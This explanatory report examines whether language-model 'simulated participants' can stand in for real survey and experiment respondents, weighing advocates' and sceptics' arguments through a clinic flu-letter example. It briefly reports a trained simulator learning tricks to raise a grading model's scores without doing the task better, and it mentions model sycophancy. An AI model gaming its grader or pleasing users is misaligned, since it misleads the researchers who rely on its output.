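# Fluent language-model output as evidence about human behaviour

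## How language models are used to stand in for people

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and by picking one word after another it can write a letter, hold a conversation or fill in a questionnaire. Since the early 2020s, social scientists, pollsters and companies have collected answers from models instead of people. They describe a person to the model, ask it a question, and record the reply as though that person had given it. These stand-ins are known in the literature as silicon samples, AI surrogates or synthetic respondents. This report uses the term simulated participants.

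Researchers disagree about how much the models' answers reveal about real people. Some think a close match with human data justifies trusting the answers, some deny this, and others accept the answers only after correcting them against a human sample.

### From training text to an answer

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the name "silicon sampling" and set out how the method works. A language model is a probability distribution

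p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

over tokens, which are words or pieces of words: it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, given all the tokens so far. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not; after "Can you eat" the order reverses. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The text that the model starts from is its context.

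Training adjusts the probabilities to fit a very large body of human writing. For GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Argyle and colleagues used, this was more than 45 terabytes of text. The method relies on that text having been written by many different kinds of people. If the context indicates what kind of person is writing, the probabilities should shift towards what such people tend to write.

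Developers then put most models through instruction tuning, further training which turns a system that only continues documents into a helpful assistant that follows requests. This training affects simulated answers, because a helpful assistant is not a typical person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ODYSSIM* that it pushes models towards a uniform and overly agreeable manner. They therefore started from models without instruction tuning and trained them on 21.4 million recorded interactions, mostly from conversations, role-play and psychological tasks. Most researchers, though, use an ordinary assistant model and change only the context.

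Researchers do this with a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should answer as. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs as a short first-person backstory, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and let GPT-3 continue the text. With assistant models, the second person is more common. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated the 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey in Singapore. Their prompt to GPT-5.4 began with an adapted version of the interviewer's script, in which the year is 2020 and a researcher has come to ask what people value in life. It then listed fourteen facts about one real respondent, including age, sex, home language, schooling, job, religion and ethnicity, and instructed the model to answer according to this persona.

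Taking the personas from a real survey also corrects for who writes on the internet. Suppose a researcher wants the share of a country's voters who will choose some candidate, V. Asked with no persona, a model gives an answer that reflects the mixture of backgrounds in its training text, and that mixture differs from the electorate. Argyle and colleagues instead drew the backgrounds B from a nationally representative survey, and in effect computed

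P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

with P(B) from the survey and only P(V | B), the vote given a background, from the model. The correction repairs the mixture of backgrounds. It does nothing for a model that is wrong about how people of a given background vote.

Researchers then ask the survey question, usually in its original wording with numbered options, and the model returns the number of an option. Lam and colleagues collected 30 sets of answers for each of their 2,012 respondents, 60,360 in all. Some researchers let the model answer in its own words first. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a procedure that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive for testing new product ideas. The model writes a free-text reaction, and software places it on a rating scale by measuring how close its meaning is to a set of reference statements.

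In principle, each reply is one random draw from the range of answers that people of that description would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this on GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They paired personas with opinion questions and ran each pair 50 times. In 57 per cent of the pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 per cent of calls. Variety in a simulated survey therefore largely reflects differences between the personas, and much less the differences among people who share a description.

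### The main forms

The simplest way to simulate a participant is to give a language model a persona prompt made of demographic facts. The researcher needs only a table of ages, jobs and party preferences, and each simulated participant represents a type of person.

A digital twin stands in for one person, and its prompt contains that person's own earlier answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer questioned 1,052 US adults for about two hours each on their life stories and views. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own answers to questions left out of the prompt. The participants answered again two weeks later, which showed how consistently people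 reproduce their own answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins, with answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions.

In other simulations, the participants interact with one another. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues created a small virtual town of characters, each run by a language model with a biography and a record of what had happened to it, and let them plan their days and talk. The researchers then asked human judges how believable the characters were.

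A company that builds a customer-service agent can test it on customers played by a second language model. In the τ-bench test, one model receives a customer's goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and writes the customer's messages, while the agent under test tries to resolve the request within the airline's or shop's rules. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave their information earlier and more completely, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

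### Who uses them, and why

Much of the commercial use is in market research. Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells surveys of what it calls agentic twins of real consumers. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* that investors valued the company at $2 billion and that the pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Political campaigns are another market. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Pollsters have mostly tested the method. In the Pew Research Center study *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that polls of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly.

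The most obvious attraction is low cost. Lam and colleagues paid about $302 for their 60,360 sets of answers when they put all the questions into one prompt, which took about 50 hours of computing time. Sending the questions in separate blocks doubled the price and took 335 hours. Almost no research group could afford to interview 60,000 people in their homes, as the World Values Survey mostly does.

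Simulation may also ease the problem of non-response, which distorts ordinary surveys when people who decline to take part differ from those who agree. But models also refuse some tasks that look harmful, which generally makes a simulation worse (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*). *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists researchers' other hopes for simulation: reaching elites and small minorities, fielding questionnaires too long for people to sit through, and putting questions to people of past decades. In most of these cases human answers are scarce or missing, so there is little to check the simulation against. More modestly, researchers run a planned experiment on simulated participants to find confusing instructions or choose among designs before running it on people. Anthis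 and colleagues, who advocate the method, recommend it for now mainly for pilot and exploratory studies.

### What "human-like" can mean

Advocates and critics both call simulated answers human-like, or deny that they are, and they often have different properties in mind.

Surface resemblance is how closely a text resembles human writing in tone, style or content, as judged by a reader. To measure it, Argyle and colleagues had people and GPT-3 list four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, then asked 2,873 judges which lists came from a person. The judges attributed 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists to people.

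Behavioural match is agreement between simulated and human data on measured outcomes, such as the average answer or the effect of an experiment. Readers cannot judge it from a single reply. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Language models almost always choose 19 or 20, while human choices range widely, with a median of 17. Either of the models' usual choices is easy to justify, so a judge who saw just one of them with its explanation would have no reason to be suspicious.

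Process match means that a model reaches its answer the same way a person does. Anthis and colleagues call its absence "alienness" and give the example of small neural networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks get the sums right using trigonometric identities, which people don't use to read a clock.

A model can produce human-like text, predict human behaviour, or work through human-like processes, and it can have any of these properties without the others. A formula fitted to old vaccination records may predict next year's uptake well, although it writes no prose and has nothing resembling a patient's thoughts. Argyle and colleagues proposed criteria for a usable model that mix these properties. One requires that readers be unable to tell its text from human text, and another requires that it reproduce the relationships between ideas, demographics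 and behaviour found in human data. They also suggest that human-like output stems from human-like associations between concepts, which is a claim about process.

All of these uses involve inferring something about people from a model's output. Whether the model understands its answers or has a mind is a separate question, because an inner life is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting patients accurately.

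### Two reminder letters

Suppose a group of clinics has 20,000 patients aged 65 or over who have not yet had this winter's flu vaccine, and has drafted two reminder letters. Letter A gives the opening hours and a telephone number for booking. Letter B gives the patient an appointment, already booked, and a number to call to change it. Before printing either letter, the clinics create 1,000 simulated participants with the ages, sexes, neighbourhoods and medical histories of typical patients. They show each participant both letters and ask which would be more likely to get them vaccinated, and why. Letter B is chosen by 720 participants and Letter A by 280. The reasons are convincing. One simulated widower writes that he always means to ring and then the week is gone, and a simulated grandmother writes that she would hate to waste a slot someone else could use.

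The clinics have learned only that this model, with these prompts, picks letter B about 72 per cent of the time. The usual margin of error on that figure is just under 3 percentage points, and 10,000 simulated participants would cut it to less than 1. A larger simulated sample gives a more precise estimate of what the model would answer, but it does not reduce any difference between the model and the patients.

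The clinics want to know something else, and a few statistical terms help to state it. The population is the full set of people that a conclusion is about, here the 20,000 unvaccinated older patients of these clinics, and not "patients" or "people" in general. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome that an experiment's manipulation causes. Let Y be 1 if a patient gets the vaccine within eight weeks and 0 if not. The target quantity is then

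τ = E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)],

the share of the population that would get vaccinated if everyone received letter B, minus the share if everyone received letter A. If the shares are 33 and 30 per cent, τ is 3 percentage points, or 600 extra vaccinations. No one can observe both shares, since each patient gets one letter, but the clinics could estimate τ by sending A to a random half of the patients and B to the rest.

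The 72 per cent measures stated preferences between two letters seen side by side, whereas τ concerns what patients do after receiving one. That gap would remain even if the clinics had surveyed 1,000 real patients, because people misjudge what will get them to an appointment. Simulation adds a second gap, between the model's answers and those real patients would have given.

An average can also hide differences that matter to the clinics. Statisticians usually measure spread, which is how much individuals differ from the average, by the standard deviation. Suppose patients rate their intention to get vaccinated from 0 to 10 and the mean is 6. Everyone may have answered 6, with a standard deviation of 0, or half may have answered 2 and half 10, with a standard deviation of 4. A good letter might persuade almost anyone in the first group, but half of the second group has already decided to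 come.

A subgroup is a part of the population that shares some characteristic, and the treatment effect can differ between subgroups. Suppose 16,000 of the patients have had a flu vaccine before, and letter B raises their uptake by 4 percentage points. The other 4,000 never have, and letter B lowers their uptake by 1 point because some of them resent an appointment they did not ask for. Letter B then gains 640 vaccinations and loses 40, which is the same overall effect of 3 points. The clinics would do best to send letter B to the first group and letter A to the second.

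## The case for treating human-like output as evidence about people

In the clinics' simulation, 720 of 1,000 simulated patients picked letter B. The clinics can learn something about real patients from this result only if the model's answers are systematically connected to what people think and do. Advocates of simulation argue that the training text provides this connection. People wrote it, and their writing reflects their beliefs and habits, so a model that predicts the text well must have learned some of the regularities behind it. On this view, a persona prompt makes the model draw on text written by a certain kind of person.

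### Text as a trace of its writers

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas worked out the first half of this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He treats writing as a process in three stages. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U. In symbols, with ~ for "drawn from",

(B, D) ~ p(B, D), I ~ p(I | B, D), U ~ p(U | I).

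A model in training receives only U, but the hidden stages still help to predict it. Someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other odd beliefs, and a model that takes this into account will predict the rest of the page better than one that uses only information about vegetables. Since training improves the model's predictions, the model should end up with some internal record of what sort of person is writing.

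Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe the statements in set A, type B authors believe those in set B, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements its author believes. Suppose the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. If an article opens with four statements from set A, a type B author cannot have written it, and a type O author would open that way only once in 16 times. The best guess for the fifth statement is therefore another from set A, although the encyclopedia as a whole contains both sets equally.

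Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without giving it any information about their authors. For 98 per cent of new articles, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through the article. When he set the internal state to its average value for type A articles, the network produced type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

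He also describes a case with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Reviewers state their attitude openly, though, so it is easier to learn from text than how a patient reacts to a letter. Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer approximate and partial versions of a writer's beliefs and goals, and he denies that this makes them human-like in general.

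The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) go further in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, where they call language models "implicit computational models of humans". They propose using them as economists use *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person who always chooses rationally in his own interest. A researcher gives the model a budget, information and preferences, and observes what it chooses. The three economists repeated several published experiments this way and got qualitatively similar results. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for such simulations.

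Most researchers now work with assistant models, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, extend the argument to these in *The Persona Selection Model*. They reason that a model cannot predict how a web forum discussion will continue without simulating the participants, including their goals and writing styles, and so it learns a large repertoire of characters. Later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant, which the model then plays by default. On this account, a persona prompt selects a different character. Their evidence includes findings that models represent the assistant internally in the same terms as other characters from the training text. They are unsure how complete the account is. The account also raises a problem for simulating people, because the repertoire includes fictional characters and fictional AI systems. A simulated widower may therefore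 draw as much on novels as on the writing of real widowers.

### Algorithmic fidelity

The second half of the argument, about persona prompts, responds to critics who described language models as biased, as if each model had one bias. Argyle and colleagues replied that a model contains the many biases of different groups of people, and that the right prompt selects among them. When prompted as a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats with the words "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". When prompted as an extremely liberal Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic.

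They call the property that makes this useful algorithmic fidelity. It is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model accurately mirror the relationships found in a range of human groups. The core assumption is that a model's text comes from a combination of many probability distributions, which can be written as

p(answer | prompt) = Σₖ p(answer | group k) · p(group k | prompt).

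With a good persona prompt, the model's answer comes almost entirely from one group's distribution of answers. The assumption is about groups, and Argyle and colleagues do not claim that a model can simulate a particular individual.

They proposed four criteria that a model should meet, at a minimum, before social scientists use it:

1. Social Science Turing Test: readers cannot tell the generated responses from comparable human texts.
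2. Backward continuity: readers can work out key facts in the persona prompt, such as the person's party, from the response.
3. Forward continuity: the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern correspondence: the responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

The Turing Test criterion concerns whether readers can spot the machine, and both continuity criteria concern the content of a response and how well it fits the persona. A model with a crude idea of Republicans could do well on all three, because stereotypes are easy to recognise and people do use them. Pattern correspondence is harder to meet with stereotypes, because it requires comparing the output with what people of different backgrounds have been found to think and do. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, but they ask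 for repeated support across several data sources, measures and groups.

GPT-3 did fairly well on all four. Judges who read the four-word lists guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 per cent of the human lists and 52.2 per cent of GPT-3's, where random guessing would give 33 per cent. For the next test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had it complete a sentence saying whom that person voted for. GPT-3's Republican share was 39.1 per cent for 2012, against 40.4 per cent among the real respondents, and 43.2 against 47.7 per cent for 2016. For the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended, it was 47.2 against 41.2 per cent, an error large enough to reverse the forecast of most elections.

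Each respondent's simulated vote closely matched the vote they reported, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 across the three elections. But the prompt included the respondent's party, which is enough to predict how most Americans vote. The match was poor for pure independents, whose votes can't be predicted from party.

In the most demanding test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth. They then measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The associations involving GPT-3's answers differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average. This is good evidence of pattern correspondence in US politics, the only domain they tested, but each simulated participant had eleven human answers to build on.

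### Turing Experiments

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, made the first systematic attempt to assess models by replicating human studies instead of relying on readers' impressions. They objected that success in Turing's original imitation game, where a machine has to pass for one person in conversation, is weak evidence of which people and behaviours a model can simulate. In what they call a Turing Experiment, a program runs a whole study on simulated participants and compares the results with those from real ones.

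Aher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who differed only in name, combining 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups, with "Mr" and "Ms". For each person, the program wrote the beginning of a record, for example that Ms Olson had to say whether a certain sentence was grammatical, and a model completed it. Models are sensitive to wording, so the researchers had to adjust their prompts. They looked only at how often the model gave a usable answer, not at whether the result agreed with the human study, which kept them from tuning the simulation until it produced the finding they wanted.

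They simulated four well-known studies with a series of OpenAI models:

- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, and if the second player rejects, both get nothing. People usually reject very unfair offers, although any offer is better than nothing. The largest model they tried reproduced this pattern, while smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate.
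- Garden path sentences are grammatical but mislead the reader, as in "The old man the boat". People tend to judge them ungrammatical, and the largest model's simulated participants did too.
- In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks of increasing strength, which were in fact fake. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 continued to the end, or 65 per cent. Of the 100 simulated ones, 75 did. With only 40 people, the human figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the two results are compatible.
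- The wisdom of crowds is the finding that people's guesses at a quantity scatter widely while the middle guess often lies close to the truth. Here the simulation failed. When asked for facts such as the melting point of aluminium, most participants simulated with the newer models gave exactly the right figure.

Aher and colleagues called this failure the hyper-accuracy distortion. The middle answer was right, as it often is among people, but the variation between answers had disappeared. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and if anything worse. Aher and colleagues suspect the cause was the training that makes newer models more truthful, since earlier models did not show the distortion. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon, and the child in it divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour, gets 3,982 hours, and converts that to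 166 days. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) applies the four criteria of Argyle and colleagues to free-text answers and treats hyper-accuracy as an especially vivid failure of algorithmic fidelity.

Some of the successes are weaker evidence than others. In the simulated Ultimatum Game, men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60 per cent of the time, while women accepted the same offer from a man 20 per cent of the time. Experiments with people have found gender differences only inconsistently, so there is no settled human result to compare with this large gap. The models' training data also almost certainly included descriptions of the classic studies, so Aher and colleagues wrote new garden path sentences, a new obedience scenario and new general-knowledge questions.

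### What followed the early papers

The models in these papers are now several generations old, and the papers matter mostly for the tests they introduced. Later researchers applied the same idea on a larger scale. Hewitt and colleagues compared simulated and human results across 70 survey experiments, Park and colleagues built digital twins from interviews, and Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur on data from 160 psychology experiments.

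Some researchers suspect that assistant training makes a model worse at simulating people. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), by members of the original team, examines this by comparing versions of six open models with and without such training. Anthis and colleagues describe the results as mixed, so using a model without assistant training does not reliably help.

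Training a model specifically to simulate people has worked better. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou and colleagues scored models on 23 tasks that involve simulating or judging human behaviour. Training on recorded human interactions raised one small model's average score from 26.9 to 41.1 out of 100. After further training on the individual tasks, their model came first or tied for first on 8 of the 23, more than any single leading general-purpose model. When it played customers in τ-bench, its reactions to the agent scored 93.2 for similarity to real customers' reactions, compared with 93.5 for real customers. On some tasks, a second language model graded the answers during training, and the model learned tricks that raised its grades without improving its simulation. Zhou and colleagues had to build detectors to catch these tricks.

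### Five obstacles and a programme

In 2025, Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 of these studies and argued that simulation is worth developing. Their claim is about what researchers can achieve with more work. They list five obstacles and propose ways around each.

Anthis and colleagues discuss the lack of variety seen in the number game under the heading of diversity. To address it, they recommend prompts with much more information about each person, and settings that make the model pick less probable words more often. A researcher can also ask the model to state how a whole population's answers would be distributed. The studies that tried this had poor results, and one team called the distributions "wildly inaccurate".

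Anthis and colleagues use "bias" to mean systematic error about particular groups, which differs from the usual sense of the word. About 90 per cent of the chief executives of the largest US companies are men, so a model that avoids stereotypes by simulating equal numbers of men and women becomes less accurate. A model that simulates mostly male pharmacists is also inaccurate, because 60 per cent of US pharmacists are now women. Stating someone's race or sex in the prompt can lead the model to produce a stereotype, and hinting at it with a name brings in other associations, such as social class. Anthis and colleagues prefer to give the model richer information about the person, and they note that Park and colleagues' interviews narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups.

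Sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, makes a model a poor stand-in for a stubborn person, and GPT-4 was more trusting than people in trust games. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict, as an expert, how other people would respond, rather than to play a person itself. A helpful assistant should be good at making accurate forecasts.

The last two obstacles, alienness and generalisation, are harder. Alienness means that a model does not reach its answers by the process people use. It shows up in simulated personality tests, where the overall patterns look right but the correlations between traits are much too strong. Generalisation means staying accurate for populations, questions and situations that researchers have not yet studied. Anthis and colleagues concede that better prompts and training may not fully solve either problem. They look to research on how models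 work internally, better theories of what a simulation has to match, and general progress in AI. They expect models to become more human-like as they improve, since minds and models both adapt to represent the same world accurately. This is the weakest part of their case, because in the hyper-accuracy distortion a model became less like people as it became more accurate.

One proposed test of generalisation is for researchers to publish a simulation's predictions, alongside those of human experts, before anyone collects the human data. The model then cannot reproduce the results from its training data, and failures become public as well as successes.

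They advise keeping to pilot and exploratory studies for now, where a mistake does little harm because people will take part in the real study later. The more ambitious uses they foresee are repeating published experiments, checking how much a result depends on the researcher's choices and, eventually, running complete studies with no human participants. Anthis sounded more enthusiastic in an interview with Stanford (2025), where he called the models "remarkably similar to people".

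### Validate, then simulate

Many researchers go further than this advice. They show that simulated and human results match in a setting where both exist, then use the simulation where no human results exist. Hullman and colleagues call this approach validate-then-simulate, a name they take from Kozlowski and Evans's *Simulating Subjects* (2025). One group found that models behave like people in the trust games they tested, and proposed using models to study human trust in general. Another found that simulated shoppers respond realistically to prices, and proposed using them to learn what consumers want. Argyle and colleagues had already suggested that, once a model has shown algorithmic fidelity on a topic, researchers can use it without human data.

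The clinics could do the same. Suppose that last winter they ran a real trial of two other letters, one plain and one signed by the patient's own doctor, and the signature raised uptake by 2 percentage points. They simulate that trial and also get 2 points. Encouraged by the match, they simulate letters A and B and print whichever does better.

The argument has two steps. In the validation step, the clinics compare the simulated effect with the human effect for last winter's letters and find only a small gap. In the extension step, they assume that the gap is also small for letters A and B. The conclusion depends on this second step, which the validation data do not test. Last winter's trial involved no pre-booked appointments, so it cannot show whether the model accurately predicts how patients respond to getting one they did not ask for. *Validating language models as study participants*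 describes the same assumption in published work, where authors imply that because a model reproduced the important structure in the example cases, it will do so in related ones.

Social scientists have accepted a similar argument for convenience samples, which are made up of people who are easy to recruit, such as students or paid online workers. These people differ from the general population, but comparisons showed that experiments on them often find similar treatment effects. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) proposes judging simulated participants by the same standard, since they may misrepresent what the population is like and still give the right treatment effect.

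This standard is fair, and it is easier for a simulation to meet than matching every answer. But we can expect online workers to keep resembling other people in the next experiment because they are people. For simulated participants, that expectation has to rest on the argument from training text. That argument is most persuasive on topics people have written about at length, and researchers already have human data on many of those.

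How far the extension reaches also matters. Some researchers change only the number of rounds in a game, while others extend to people of past decades, whose answers no one can check. Hullman and colleagues describe one situation in which the extension is sound. Researchers define every setting of interest in advance, such as all combinations of players and budgets in a game, and collect human data for a random selection of them. The model's accuracy in that selection is then a fair estimate of its accuracy in the rest. Most studies instead choose their test cases because human results are available.

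The validation step has its own weakness. Researchers who simulate a study often have to adjust the procedure before a model gives stable results, and *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025) points out that this gives them many more choices than repeating a study with people would. If they make those choices while looking at the human results, they can produce a match that will not recur in the next setting. Aher and colleagues' rule for adjusting prompts guards against this. Kozlowski and Evans list six weaknesses of current models, including uniform answers and the lack of a body, and conclude that validation against human data "remains essential".

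Researchers can also reverse the order, an approach Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate. The clinics would simulate patients' responses to twenty possible letters, pick the two that look most promising, and send each to a random half of a group of real patients. The model would only need to identify good candidates. If its candidates were poor, the clinics would lose some time and the chance of a better letter, but they would not mistake the model's predictions for their patients' responses.

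## The case against inferring anything about people from resemblance

Advocates expect a model that matches human data in one setting to match it in new ones, because of the text it was trained on. Sceptics think the training text is too weak a reason to expect this, and some hold that resemblance between a model's answers and people's answers never justifies a conclusion about people. They give several separate arguments for this, some much stronger than others.

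### Whose answers, and to which questions

Psychologists have often drawn conclusions about people in general from narrow samples, mostly from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). They have also relied on artificial tasks that leave out the setting in which people normally act. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025), the psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri argue that investing in simulated participants, or "surrogates", could entrench these practices, even though surrogates appear to offer a remedy because a researcher can describe anyone in a persona prompt. They argue that it could also create "illusions of generalizability", in which researchers believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. Their earlier article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding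 in scientific research* (2024), listed the surrogate as one of four visions that scientists have of AI.

The clinics' simulation shows how such an illusion could arise. Suppose that 600 of the 20,000 patients speak mainly Bengali. A telephone survey in English might reach nine of them, and the clinics would see that they knew little about this group. A simulation can include all 600, or 6,000, so the results would show no gap. But the clinics supplied only descriptions of these patients, and the model may have learned about such people mostly from what others have written about them. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2024) notes in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* that the training text over-represents WEIRD populations, especially their young and publicly vocal members. When models answer for marginalised groups, their answers have resembled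 outsiders' imitations more than the groups' own descriptions of themselves.

The tasks can be narrow in the same way. The clinics' simulation leaves out the patient's home, where a letter may lie unopened among the bills for a week. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) describes an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers mistake the questions that automated tools can handle for all the questions they could ask about social life. Crockett also notes that companies change their commercial models without warning, so a simulation that the clinics checked in September may behave differently in November.

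A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls this critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes models that replace participants from models that help researchers study a wider range of real people. The clinics could, for example, have a model draft a Bengali questionnaire and then give it to Bengali-speaking patients. According to the reply, human research stays narrow because cross-cultural studies are expensive, some communities resist the usual ways of recruiting, and past populations are out of reach. It argues that models can lower these barriers if researchers also validate the results with people. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) makes a similar argument about tasks, saying that progress in AI should let researchers study behaviour in more natural settings without giving up experimental control.

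The reply largely concedes the objection to simulated participants and defends a different use of the technology. It also works least well for past populations, because researchers can check a simulation of people who have died only against the documents those people left. Still, Crockett and Messeri describe a risk. They identify the groups and settings where a simulation is most likely to be wrong, and researchers can test it wherever some of those people are alive and willing to answer.

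### Decoys and a proof

A more radical objection is that current systems are the wrong kind of thing to learn from. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) calls them decoys, because they can look like human minds but do not approximate human behaviour. It argues that researchers who use decoys in place of participants distort their own understanding of human thought. It also argues, with a supporting mathematical proof, that any system built in the next few decades will be a decoy, because training on human data cannot produce anything like a human mind in a realistic amount of time.

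The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one. Dr Ingenia can draw error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, existing or future. The goal is an algorithm A, no longer than some maximum length K, that is slightly more human-like than guesswork:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 in a given situation, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The algorithm has to beat random guessing by the margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method doesn't have to find such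 an algorithm every time, only with non-negligible probability.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. They show that AI-by-Learning is intractable by connecting it to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. In the puzzle, a computer receives pairs (x, y) from an unknown source, where x is a string of zeros and ones and y is a single 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which of these is true is intractable.
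2. Suppose that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.
3. Give this method pairs from the puzzle, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. Run it many times, test the resulting algorithms on new pairs, and keep the best one.
4. If the best algorithm clearly beats coin-tossing, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does. The method has now solved the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning therefore cannot exist.

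Like other results of this type, the proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a more serious problem. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on data about human behaviour, so it could fail on the puzzle's data without contradiction. The proof works only if the method must learn from every source of data that a computer can efficiently sample, including cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that no one can feasibly work backwards from the result. Computer scientists have long known that no efficient method can learn everything.

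To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that computers cannot efficiently learn to label those photographs, although they have already done so. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a medium grey.

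Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because their hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data and a very low target. Guerzhoy answers that they also made the task harder by requiring success on arbitrary data. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess), and some learning methods suit some structures especially well. He claims only that no one has proved human behaviour unlearnable. One possible repair to the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which no one has. Another starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages with a secret key. The encrypted messages would be unpredictable to anyone without the key, but Guerzhoy replies that predicting them is not a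 natural or interesting problem.

Even a sound proof would have little bearing on the flu letters, because the clinics need only two percentages, for one population and one winter. The proof would rule out an algorithm that behaves like a person as situations grow without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues extend the result to broad capacities such as language and reasoning, because people also use these in an unlimited range of situations.

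Without the proof, the claim that models are decoys depends on evidence. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which systems seemed human-like in loose tests and then failed stricter ones, which is a good reason to demand strict tests. But they also hold that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. If that rule were applied to every success, no test could count against their claim.

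### Prediction without explanation

Van Rooij and Guest have a better argument that does not need the proof. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they point out that people could predict the tides long before they could explain them by the moon's gravity. A tide table predicts the height of the water but does not explain the tides. In the same way, a model can predict what people will do without explaining why they do it.

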